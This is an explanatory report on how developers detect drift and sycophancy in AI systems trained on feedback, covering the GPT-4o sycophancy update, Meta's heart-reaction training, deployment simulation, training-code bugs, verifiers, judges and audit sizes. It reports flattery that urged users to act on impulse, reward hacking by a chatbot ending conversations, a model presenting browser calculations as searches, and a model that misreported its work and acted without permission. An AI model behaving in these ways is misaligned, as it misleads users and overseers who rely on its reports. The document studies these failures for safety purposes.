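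Several differences could explain why people's ratings rose in this loop but fell in the essay experiment. Yuan and colleagues' model had learned to judge partly from human rankings, and it scored each answer separately, without a shared history of feedback and revisions. The loop also had some outside control, because a different company's model, Claude 2, helped decide when to stop each round of training. Finally, the loop had only two rounds of self-judged training, which may have been too few for a similar decline to appear. The essays' human ratings fell only in the last of five revisions, and training on majority-vote rewards can run for hundreds of steps before it collapses.

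## Observations of deployed systems

Developers of a deployed chatbot have no gold reward, so they have to judge each new version by imperfect measures. OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of a case where it misjudged a new version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. As with earlier updates, OpenAI trained the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then used reinforcement learning with several rewards. For this update, OpenAI also changed how it used user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

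Several checks before release gave conflicting results:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model behaved in practice | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |

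None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of release testing. The company weighed good scores against a few testers' unease and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

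OpenAI is sure about what it changed and what its tests found, but more tentative about the cause. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its later, fuller account, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect.

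Each change had looked beneficial on its own. To see how this can happen, suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4 points. The honest reply still scores higher after any one or two of the changes, but scores 0.2 points lower after all three. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

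In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was probably too easy to overoptimise. This inference would fit the theory of how RLHF amplifies sycophancy, but OpenAI mentions only a reward signal based on the ratings.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to expert testers. It also said it would block releases over problems with deception, hallucination or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It planned to let some users try new versions early and to list known limitations in release notes.

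### Training on heart reactions

Meta's experiment with heart reactions comes closer to isolating the effect of user feedback. Han and colleagues trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in how much weight the reward for hearts had. They assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts:

| | No weight | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
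|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 95% confidence intervals run from about 1% to 19% for the smaller rise and from 19% to 37% for the larger one. Both are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one person may write many prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

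A reward model's scores have no fixed zero, so the 0.25-point drop in helpfulness is easier to interpret than the equivalent 16% fall. If two replies to the same prompt differ by 0.25 points, the model predicts that annotators will prefer the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time.

The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their average length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

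Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the highest-weight version. It sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. The lower-weight version didn't repeat itself like this, but its use of "bye" still nearly tripled.

The reward model for hearts was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. The researchers therefore considered it useful only for improving tone or style. They relied on the separate safety reward to counter its bias against refusals.

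### What an A/B test leaves out

An A/B test estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\text{new version}]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\text{old version}],$$

where $Y$ is an outcome that developers record during the trial. In Meta's trial, $Y$ was whether a reply received a heart. People chose whether to leave one, and random assignment makes the model the likely cause of any difference between the groups. The trial is therefore good outside evidence about immediate reactions.

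User approval does not measure accuracy. People often ask a chatbot questions because they don't know the answer, so they may reward a confident mistake. Suppose 100 people ask each version of a chatbot whether they can stop taking a medicine. The old version tells them to speak to a doctor first, and ten give it a thumbs-up. The new version praises them for trusting their instincts, and 30 give it a thumbs-up. The trial correctly records that approval has tripled, but its data won't show if some of these people become ill a month later.

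Han and colleagues looked at one longer-term outcome before choosing hearts as a reward. In past data, new users who gave hearts to a share of the replies they received on their first day that was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week. But people who already like the assistant may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return, so training for more hearts would not necessarily bring more people back. The metrics published for the three trained versions don't include retention, and people may also return to an assistant that isn't good for them.

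OpenAI's A/B test was also weak because it used thumbs ratings to judge an update partly trained on thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would probably pass. Meta's trial of its character chatbots caught a bad version because engagement fell, but that check could miss sycophancy, which may increase both approval and use.

Averages can also hide a problem that affects only some conversations. Lambert suggests that the new GPT-4o may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, even a perfect measure of benefit might have favoured it on average. OpenAI judged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

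When a trial compares a new version of a model with an earlier one, the comparison group is also part of the feedback loop. Its members have formed habits using the earlier version, which developers may also have trained on user feedback. If each version agreed with users slightly more than the last, every trial would show only a small change, and none would compare the latest version with a model that had never learned from user feedback.

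### OpenAI's later tests and release decisions

By August 2025, OpenAI was using sycophancy scores to train its models as well as test them. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies to realistic conversations and used the scores as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests of the fast model, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

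The A/B figures come from random samples of real replies, so the improvement isn't limited to the test messages. But if the evaluation used the same kind of grader as the training, the model could have lowered its score partly by exploiting the grader's errors. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that less blatant sycophancy is a large improvement for now, but raises the concern that such training will eventually teach models to flatter people without their noticing, which would be more dangerous. A falling score could mean either that the model flatters less or that it flatters more subtly, unless people check that the grader recognises subtle cases.

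OpenAI had studied emotional reliance but left it out of its release tests in April, and later created an evaluation set for it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes this set and an October 2025 update that the company developed with more than 170 mental health experts. The addendum says the update reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

User feedback can also help developers find problems without being used as a reward. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to search users' responses for signs that a chatbot has done something wrong. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but it probably works less well for sycophancy, which often pleases the user.

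OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a broader test. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues evaluated the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

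The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases in which a type of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's forecasts of the exact rates were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

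GPT-5.1 was released with a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. OpenAI's researchers found that a simulation would have revealed the problem before release. But they later underestimated how common it would be in GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues also measured how much their forecasts depended on the choice of earlier conversations. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.2, and compared the results with its continuations of conversations begun with GPT-5.4. The results could differ because the newer model had changed the conversations, or because what people asked had changed over time. Unrealistic simulation, especially of tools such as web search, explained more of the largest errors than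 these differences did. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

The method replaces only one reply, so it can't show how a conversation would develop if the new model had written every reply. This matters for sycophancy because OpenAI said in its first account that it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

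OpenAI has since cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more capable than earlier models, but was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more often went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation is consistent with OpenAI's promise to block releases over behaviour, although the problem wasn't sycophancy. It shows only that the tests caught these two faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

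These cases can't show how often feedback makes deployed models worse. Companies choose what to disclose, and they are most likely to explain failures that the public has already noticed. A change may never be reported if users like it and no test measures it.

### Errors in the code

A programming mistake can also make a metric look normal. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title to mean any failure that the available measurements can't distinguish from normal operation. Its main training example concerns TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning.

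In one setting, TRL multiplies each token's KL penalty by a ratio that corrects for a difference between two versions of the model. Bajaj reports that the code used the average ratio for the whole answer instead of each token's own ratio. Suppose an answer has three tokens with ratios of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and uncorrected penalties of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The total penalty should be 0.45, but using the average ratio of 1 makes it 0.60, a third larger than intended. The loss and reward curves could still look normal while the model trained with this larger penalty.

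According to Bajaj, a contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with a published specification. But the evidence for this case is weak. *Evaluation Blindness* shows no curves from an affected run, and the correction's title in its reference list describes the opposite change, from each token's ratio to the average, so it is unclear which version was wrong.

A mistake involving Liger-Kernel, a library that TRL users can choose for part of the same calculation, is more clearly documented. TRL multiplies the loss by a ratio that corrects for differences between the program that generates the answers and the one that trains the model. In *Add vLLM importance sampling ratio support for GRPO loss*, yukiu00 (2026) explained that Liger-Kernel had no way to receive this ratio and ignored it. The resulting gradients, which determine how training changes the model's parameters, were about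 100 times as large as those from TRL's own code. Comparing Liger-Kernel with TRL's own code revealed a problem that neither would have reported as an error.

Such coding mistakes differ from drift caused by feedback because they would distort training even if people had written all the data. Developers can find them by checking the code against a specification or a second program. In the GPT-4o episode, nothing suggests that OpenAI miscalculated the thumbs ratings. The problem was what the ratings measured, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't have helped. Coding mistakes can also worsen drift, for example by weakening the KL penalty.

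Bajaj's other training examples, which include reward hacking and loss of variety, don't involve incorrect code. Neither does a case Bajaj cites from Pandey's study of deployed AI agents, in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the variety of its output fell 6.5-fold. The accuracy figures could be correct and still not show this decline, because they didn't measure variety.

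Bajaj also examined 36 publicly reported failures of deployed systems and classified 19 as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert revealed them. Most came to light through audits, manual reviews or complaints from users. The cases come from sources such as court records, regulators and the press, so they don't show how common silent failures are. One case is Horizon, the accounting system behind the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran British post offices. Auditors treated its records as the truth, and without independent checks the errors went undetected for years. The failure did not depend on learning or feedback.

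### Model-written text in production models

OpenAI reports that the ideal responses it uses in supervised training of deployed models include some written by other models. The *GPT-5 System Card* also lists public internet data and material from users among its training data sources. It describes filtering for quality but doesn't give the synthetic share, $\lambda$.

The synthetic share of the web isn't enough to work out $\lambda$. Suppose models wrote 40 of every 100 new pages, and a developer's filter removes 30 of those and 6 of the 60 that people wrote. That leaves 10 synthetic pages and 54 human ones, so the synthetic share is about 16%. If the developer then adds an equal amount of older human text, it falls to about 8%. Deliberately generated training data would raise it again. The source matters too, because text from a different model may introduce new errors or correct old ones.

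GPT-5 has another feedback loop that involves no synthetic text. A router decides whether the fast model or the reasoning model answers each message. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals including when users switch models, which replies they prefer and measured correctness. The first two signals depend on the router's earlier choices. Correctness could provide an outside check if OpenAI measures it independently of the models' own judgements.

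GPT-5 shows no sign of a broad collapse on factual questions compared with its predecessor. On SimpleQA, a test of short questions with known answers, GPT-5's fast model answered 46% correctly and 47% incorrectly without web access, compared with 44% and 52% for GPT-4o. Unlike users' ratings, the test's known answers provide outside ground truth. But OpenAI had changed much more than the training text between the two models, so better methods could have hidden some damage from synthetic data. An average over many questions could also miss the loss of some rare facts, as average perplexity can.

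## Ways of detecting drift, and which need outside ground truth

A monitor works from records, such as training text, losses, rewards and answers. Suppose that a loop would produce the same records, with the same probabilities, in two possible worlds. The model is accurate in world A and wrong in world B. A monitor is a rule that turns the records $D$ into an alarm or no alarm, so

$$P_A(\text{alarm})=\sum_D P_A(D)\,P(\text{alarm}\mid D)=\sum_D P_B(D)\,P(\text{alarm}\mid D)=P_B(\text{alarm}).$$

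A monitor that catches the error 90% of the time in world B therefore raises a false alarm 90% of the time in world A. Using a more sophisticated rule or collecting more records from the same loop doesn't help.

Suppose a developer inherits a closed loop whose model writes "sun" in 80% of its weather reports, and doesn't know where the model came from. The loop's records look the same whether people in the town write "sun" 80% of the time or 50%. A hundred reports written by the townspeople would almost certainly show which it is.

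Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, derive a related limit. If $X$ is the skill that a model is meant to acquire and $P_t$ is its parameters after round $t$, then in a loop with no outside signal

$$I(P_{t+1};X)\le I(P_t;X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Accuracy can still rise, because a model may make better use of what it already contains, as in the early stages of majority-vote training.

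### Assumptions that get round the limit

Extra assumptions can rule out one of the two worlds. Hardt assumes that outcomes equal a fixed signal plus $b$ times the deployed prediction. Under plain squared-error retraining, each change in the predictions is then $b$ times the change before it, so three successive models are enough to estimate the feedback:

$$b=\frac{\langle f_{t+2}-f_{t+1},\,f_{t+1}-f_t\rangle}{\lVert f_{t+1}-f_t\rVert^2}.$$

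In the earlier video example, the first model predicted watch times of 20, 40 and 60 minutes. The second predicts 24, 40 and 56, and the third predicts 27.6, 40 and 52.4. The predictions change by 4, 0 and −4 minutes, then by 0.9 times as much (3.6, 0 and −3.6), so $b=0.9$. Subtracting 0.9 times the first model's predictions from the second's leaves 6, 4 and 2 minutes, the times people would watch without promotion. The platform learns this without turning promotion off or waiting for retraining to converge.

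But if people's own interest in the first video rises from 6 to 7 minutes between the two rounds, its predictions become 20, 24 and 28.6, and the ratio of its changes is 1.15. A video with a fixed appeal of 1 minute and feedback of 1.15 would produce the same predictions, so the platform can't tell whether it has a good video with stable feedback or a poor one with runaway feedback. Hardt shows that the estimate generally fails in this way when the signal or the feedback changes over time. The estimate also assumes unlimited data. With limited data, sampling noise could easily swamp the ratio near the stable point, where successive models barely differ.

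A developer who once compared the starting model with real data can also calculate the largest error a later model could have. Suppose no probability in the first model was wrong by more than 2 percentage points, and each of ten rounds changed every probability by at most 1 point. After the tenth round, each of the model's probabilities is wrong by at most 12 points. This bound doesn't show whether the model moved towards the truth or away from it, and it fails if the true probabilities change.

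### Signals from inside the loop

Wang and colleagues tested several internal signals on loops like R-Zero, a system in which one copy of a language model writes questions and another learns to answer them. In a run of 15 rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and ended at 28.9%. Reward variance, the entropy of the model's word choices and two measures of variety in its text fluctuated without any clear warning sign of this decline.

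The paper introduces this run as R-Zero but later describes it as a plainer loop, with rewards based on true answers. R-Zero's own run peaked in round 9. If the later description is right, accuracy fell even though the rewards were correct. The model had lost variety that the two text measures did not detect. At least one of eight attempts was correct on 75.4% of problems in round 4, but on 55.6% by round 15. The number of distinct correct solutions per problem had nearly halved.

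Wang and colleagues propose a different signal, which they call learnable information gain. After each round, they fit a small language model, $M_{t-1}$, to the previous round's text. They then compare its average loss, $L$, on the new text with its loss on the old:

$$C_t=L(D_t;M_{t-1})-L(D_{t-1};M_{t-1}).$$

If the small model fits the old text exactly, the split of loss into entropy and KL divergence gives

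$$C_t=\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1})+H(q_t)-H(q_{t-1}),$$

where $q_t$ is the distribution of round $t$'s text. The alarm goes off when $C_t$ drops below a tenth of its value in the first round. In the 15-round run this happened in round 3, one round before the peak. Across six training methods, it happened one to four rounds before the peak. Wang and colleagues also claim a six-round lead over the decline itself, which they date to round 9, but accuracy had already fallen to 38.3% by round 8.

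They then used the signal to decide when to stop training. These are the average accuracies over the six methods:

| Stopping rule | Needs true answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Train for all 15 rounds | No | 39.0% |
| Stop when information gain stays low for two rounds | No | 46.3% |
| Stop when held-out accuracy stops improving | Yes | 47.0% |
| Choose the best round in hindsight | Yes | 47.2% |

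The signal gave most of the benefit of a labelled test set without using any labels. But accuracy eventually declined in all six runs, so the experiment can't show how often the alarm would stop a run that was going to keep improving. When the researchers switched a loop from maths to programming, the alarm came two rounds after accuracy peaked unless they refitted the small model to the new task.

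Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, measure variety through embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If the columns of a matrix $M$ are the embeddings of $n$ texts, with $m$ numbers each, one of their scores is essentially

$$\log\det(MM^{\top})-m\log n=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\frac{\lambda_j}{n}.$$

Each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ measures how much the texts extend along one of $m$ perpendicular directions. If they no longer extend along a direction, its eigenvalue approaches zero and the score falls sharply. The $m\log n$ term keeps the score from rising just because the sample is larger. Since the method needs only a model's outputs, outsiders can apply it to a deployed system. If the embeddings have 768 dimensions and follow a zero-mean Gaussian, the paper's error formula implies that about 5,900 texts are enough to estimate the score to within 1 nat, 95% of the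 time.

The weather example shows what each signal can detect. Suppose the previous round matched people's reports, and that each word has its own direction in the embedding. The last column is the loss of a model that matches the new round:

| Sun, rain and snow in the new round | Entropy | Information gain | SIGMA score | Loss on people's reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% (unchanged) | 1.04 | 0 | −3.47 | 1.04 |
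| 80%, 10%, 10% (narrower) | 0.64 | −0.21 | −4.83 | 1.26 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% (equally varied but wrong) | 1.04 | +0.17 | −3.47 | 1.21 |

Entropy and the SIGMA score detect narrowing, so they miss the error in the last row. Information gain detects novelty, so that error registers as new information. If the model repeats the error in the next round, the gain returns to zero. Only the loss on people's reports measures error, and it needs data from outside the loop. Narrowing can also be an improvement, so the entropy warning that Zhang proposed can be a false alarm.

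Developers can also check a corpus before training on it. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, compare it with a sample of text from before generative AI was common. They measure the variety of its vocabulary, how quickly its rarer phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. The score is

$$s=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)},$$

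where $f$ contains the three measurements, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are their average and covariance in the older text. The covariance prevents two closely related measurements from counting twice.

A high score means that the corpus differs from older human text, whether or not it contains errors. An accurate article written by a model could raise the score, and a false one written by a person might not. In a small fine-tuning test, Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy due to synthetic text. They also warn against removing more text than is synthetic. The method needs no labels, but it does need the older sample as outside data.

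In the test described earlier, which He and colleagues call Model Collapse Step, a model trains on its own majority votes until it collapses. The seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. The tests used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs whose results they were meant to predict. Starting entropy was a poor guide to how long a model would last, since in each of two model families the base version started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned version but collapsed sooner.

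The test measures how well a model's initial confidence tracks correctness, so it doesn't detect narrowing, novelty or error in a loop that is already running. It also requires true answers. A developer without them could record when the sudden jump in KL divergence that Shafayat and colleagues observed during collapse occurs, but He and colleagues didn't test this.

### Human data and expert labels

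A frozen set of human data is a simple outside check. The model can't change it, so a rising loss means the model has become worse at predicting that data. Developers have to keep the set out of training, and it becomes less relevant as language, facts and users change. It may also contain too few rare cases to show that the model has become worse at them. If the model affects outcomes, records from before deployment can't show its current effects on people.

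Fresh expert labels cover the model's current behaviour. The experts should judge a random sample of answers, preferably without seeing the model's own score or explanation, which could influence them. These labels are expensive, so it matters whether developers can prevent drift with only a few of them.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that true labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when researchers targeted them but not when they chose the problems at random. The claim comes from Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, who trained three sizes of Qwen3 on the DAPO maths problems. These are the average scores on six maths tests:

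| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True labels for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True labels for the 20% with the most harmful votes | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| The researchers' full method, with 20% true labels | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True labels for all problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Random labels made almost no difference. The full method came within about one point of full labelling on two models and four points on the third. However, besides choosing which problems to label, it trained on majority votes only where it classified them as reliable, gave less weight to the less reliable ones, and discarded the remaining problems.

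The third row is a fairer test of targeting, because training still used the majority votes for the other 80% of problems. Targeting helped the two larger models by about three points but didn't help the smallest. Choosing which problems to label also required the true answers to all of them. Random selection did better when training used only the labelled problems and none of the majority votes, so much of the full method's benefit may come from discarding bad labels.

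To decide which votes are most harmful, Wang and colleagues compare the training signals from the majority vote and the true answer. The algorithm computes each signal by subtracting the average reward in each group of solutions and dividing by the standard deviation. The score for a problem is $\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert$, where $A$ is the resulting list of numbers under the true answer and $\tilde A$ is the list under the majority vote.

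Suppose five of eight solutions give the same wrong answer and the other three are correct. The two signals are then opposites, so the score is $2\sqrt8\approx5.7$, the highest possible. If the other three are also wrong, the true answer gives no signal, and the score is only 2.8. Labels are therefore most useful for problems that the model sometimes solves but usually gets wrong. The full method predicts these scores with a small classifier trained on the labels already collected.

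Targeted labels don't give a fair estimate of accuracy, because the method picks problems the model is likely to get wrong. To use the same labels for monitoring, a developer could add some randomness to the selection and record each problem's chance of being chosen. Weighting each result by one divided by that chance then corrects the average.

### Program tests and proof checkers

Programs can check some answers far more cheaply than experts can. Gupta and Joshi find that whether these programs tend to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depends on what they check. In maths, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, often because of formatting. Software tests tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. An attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench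 Verified, a set of real software repairs. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem.

Random errors usually do less harm in training than errors a model can exploit. In one study covered by the survey, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on a maths test from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a checker wrongly rewarded answers that used the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Where exploitable errors had stalled learning, using a reliable checker on every tenth step let learning continue, though more slowly than using one throughout, and preventing collapse required a reliable checker on every second step.

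Combining voting with proof has worked better. When the proof checker Lean had to confirm the majority answer before the model earned a reward, the average score over nine tests was 35.4%, compared with 35.6% for training on true answers. Voting determined which answer to check, and Lean provided information that voting couldn't.

A checker's accuracy can also change as the model improves. One language-model verifier correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. To see how this could hide a decline, let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $u$ the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and $v$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate is

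$$a(1-v)+(1-a)u .$$

Another verifier in the survey had $u=33.6\%$ and $v=16.2\%$. With these error rates, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% lowers the pass rate by only 2.5 points. If $u$ rose to 43.6% at the same time, the pass rate wouldn't change. Developers therefore need some expert labels on current outputs to recheck the verifier's error rates.

### Independent judges and their blind spots

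Even a language model from a different company can miss an error if it judges a reply without seeing the information behind it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages, then said that it couldn't determine the cost from them. A judge that saw only this careful-sounding reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price range.

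This is the identification problem again, because the reply would look the same whether or not the passages contained the answer. A better judge can't recover information missing from its input, though it may sometimes already know the fact. On one set of claims, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 59% without the source documents, where guessing would give 50%. With the documents, they reached 78% to 80%. Kumar and colleagues, at the company Hosho, also found that judges caught nearly as many errors when given only the most relevant 11% of the source.

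Acting on feedback from a poorly informed judge can be worse than having no judge. In a test of following instructions, a system's first answers met 84% of the requirements. After the system revised them using feedback from a judge that had seen neither the user's request nor the detailed requirements, they met only 70%. Telling the system to revise without feedback raised the figure from 84% to 87%, and giving it a correct list of its failures raised it to 90%. A judge that saw the request but not the detailed requirements did almost as much harm as the judge that saw neither.

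Adding more judges helps less than you might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their verdicts were worth only about two independent votes.

Checking new material against a system's own records can be even worse. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write notes and later rely on them. A filter that accepted only notes consistent with existing ones reinforced false claims that were already in the majority. Labels showing where notes came from helped only if they correlated with whether the notes were true. When outside checks were limited, their timing mattered more than their share of the notes.

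### Randomly withholding the model

Expert labels can show whether a prediction was correct, but not what would have happened without it. To learn this, developers can withhold the model's influence from a random group. A lender could approve a small random sample of applicants that its model would reject. A video platform could stop using predicted watch time to promote some randomly chosen videos, which would show how appealing they are without assuming that feedback is linear.

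In the earlier radiotherapy example, the hospital stopped treating patients with fast-growing tumours, and the retrained model correctly predicted that 30% would survive. Suppose the hospital instead gave radiotherapy to a random half of these patients. Survival would be 50% in the treated half and 30% in the other. With about 93 patients in each group, the hospital would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomising patients would be ethical only if doctors were unsure whether the treatment helped.

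A chatbot company could keep a random group of users on a version that had never been trained on user feedback. It could then compare each new version with that one, instead of only with the previous version, as is usual. The groups would not be completely separate, since people in the random group may have used earlier versions or read text that the newer one wrote. The company would also detect only effects on the outcomes it measures.

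### What an audit costs

The cost of an audit depends on how small a change it has to detect. Suppose a model's accuracy used to be $p_0$ and has fallen to $p_1$. For a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of labels is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2 .$$

For a fall from 80% to 75%, this gives about 530. The cost changes greatly with the circumstances:

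| What the developer has to detect | Approximate sample |
|---|---|
| A fall from a known 80% to 75% | 530 labels |
| The same fall, estimating both versions' accuracy from separate samples | 2,190 labels |
| The same fall, using the 33.6%/16.2% verifier instead of experts | 2,450 verdicts |
| A fall from 80% to 75% within a group that makes up 1% of cases, sampling that group directly | 530 labels |
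| The same fall within the group, sampling all cases at random | 53,000 labels |
| The same fall within the group, using only overall accuracy | 5 million labels |

The 53,000 random labels are necessary because only one in a hundred belongs to the affected group. A developer who can't identify the group has to detect the fall in overall accuracy, which is only 0.05 percentage points, and this is why the last figure is so large. Deciding in advance which groups matter and sampling them separately therefore takes far fewer labels. However, checking more groups increases the risk of false alarms. With a standard correction for this, each of 20 groups would need about 990 labels.

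Testing both versions on the same questions also reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose only the old version is right on 7% of questions, and only the new version is right on 2%. About 280 questions would then be enough to detect the five-point fall.

Results for individual questions can reveal changes that the average hides. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study of majority-vote training found that three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve 0.7%, while their average single-answer accuracy stayed level or rose.

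Finding even one case of a rare failure requires a larger sample. GPT-5.4's calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, so a reviewer would have to read about 8,500 random replies for a 95% chance of finding a case. Repeated audits also increase the chance of a false alarm. A developer who runs a separate test with a 5% false-alarm rate after each of 15 rounds has a 54% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing has changed.

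### How a fixed audit set wears out

An audit set can stop being independent even if nobody trains on it, if it is used to choose between models. Suppose a developer has 530 audit questions and 20 candidate models, each with a true accuracy of 75%. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 78.5% on average. The best of 100 would score about 79.7%, which would hide nearly all of a fall in true accuracy from 80% to 75%. On new questions, the chosen model would still average 75%.

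Real candidates often make the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. It also shrinks as the audit set grows, but halving it takes four times as many questions. A more practical approach is to choose models with one set and keep another for occasional audits. Once the developers use an audit's results to change or select a model, the next audit needs new questions.

Public tests can also end up in training data. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used test. The model reproduced the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In another study, training the same Qwen model with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers disagree about how much of the gain from random rewards came from memorised problems. But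 on a newer test that the model hadn't seen, only correct rewards produced stable improvement.
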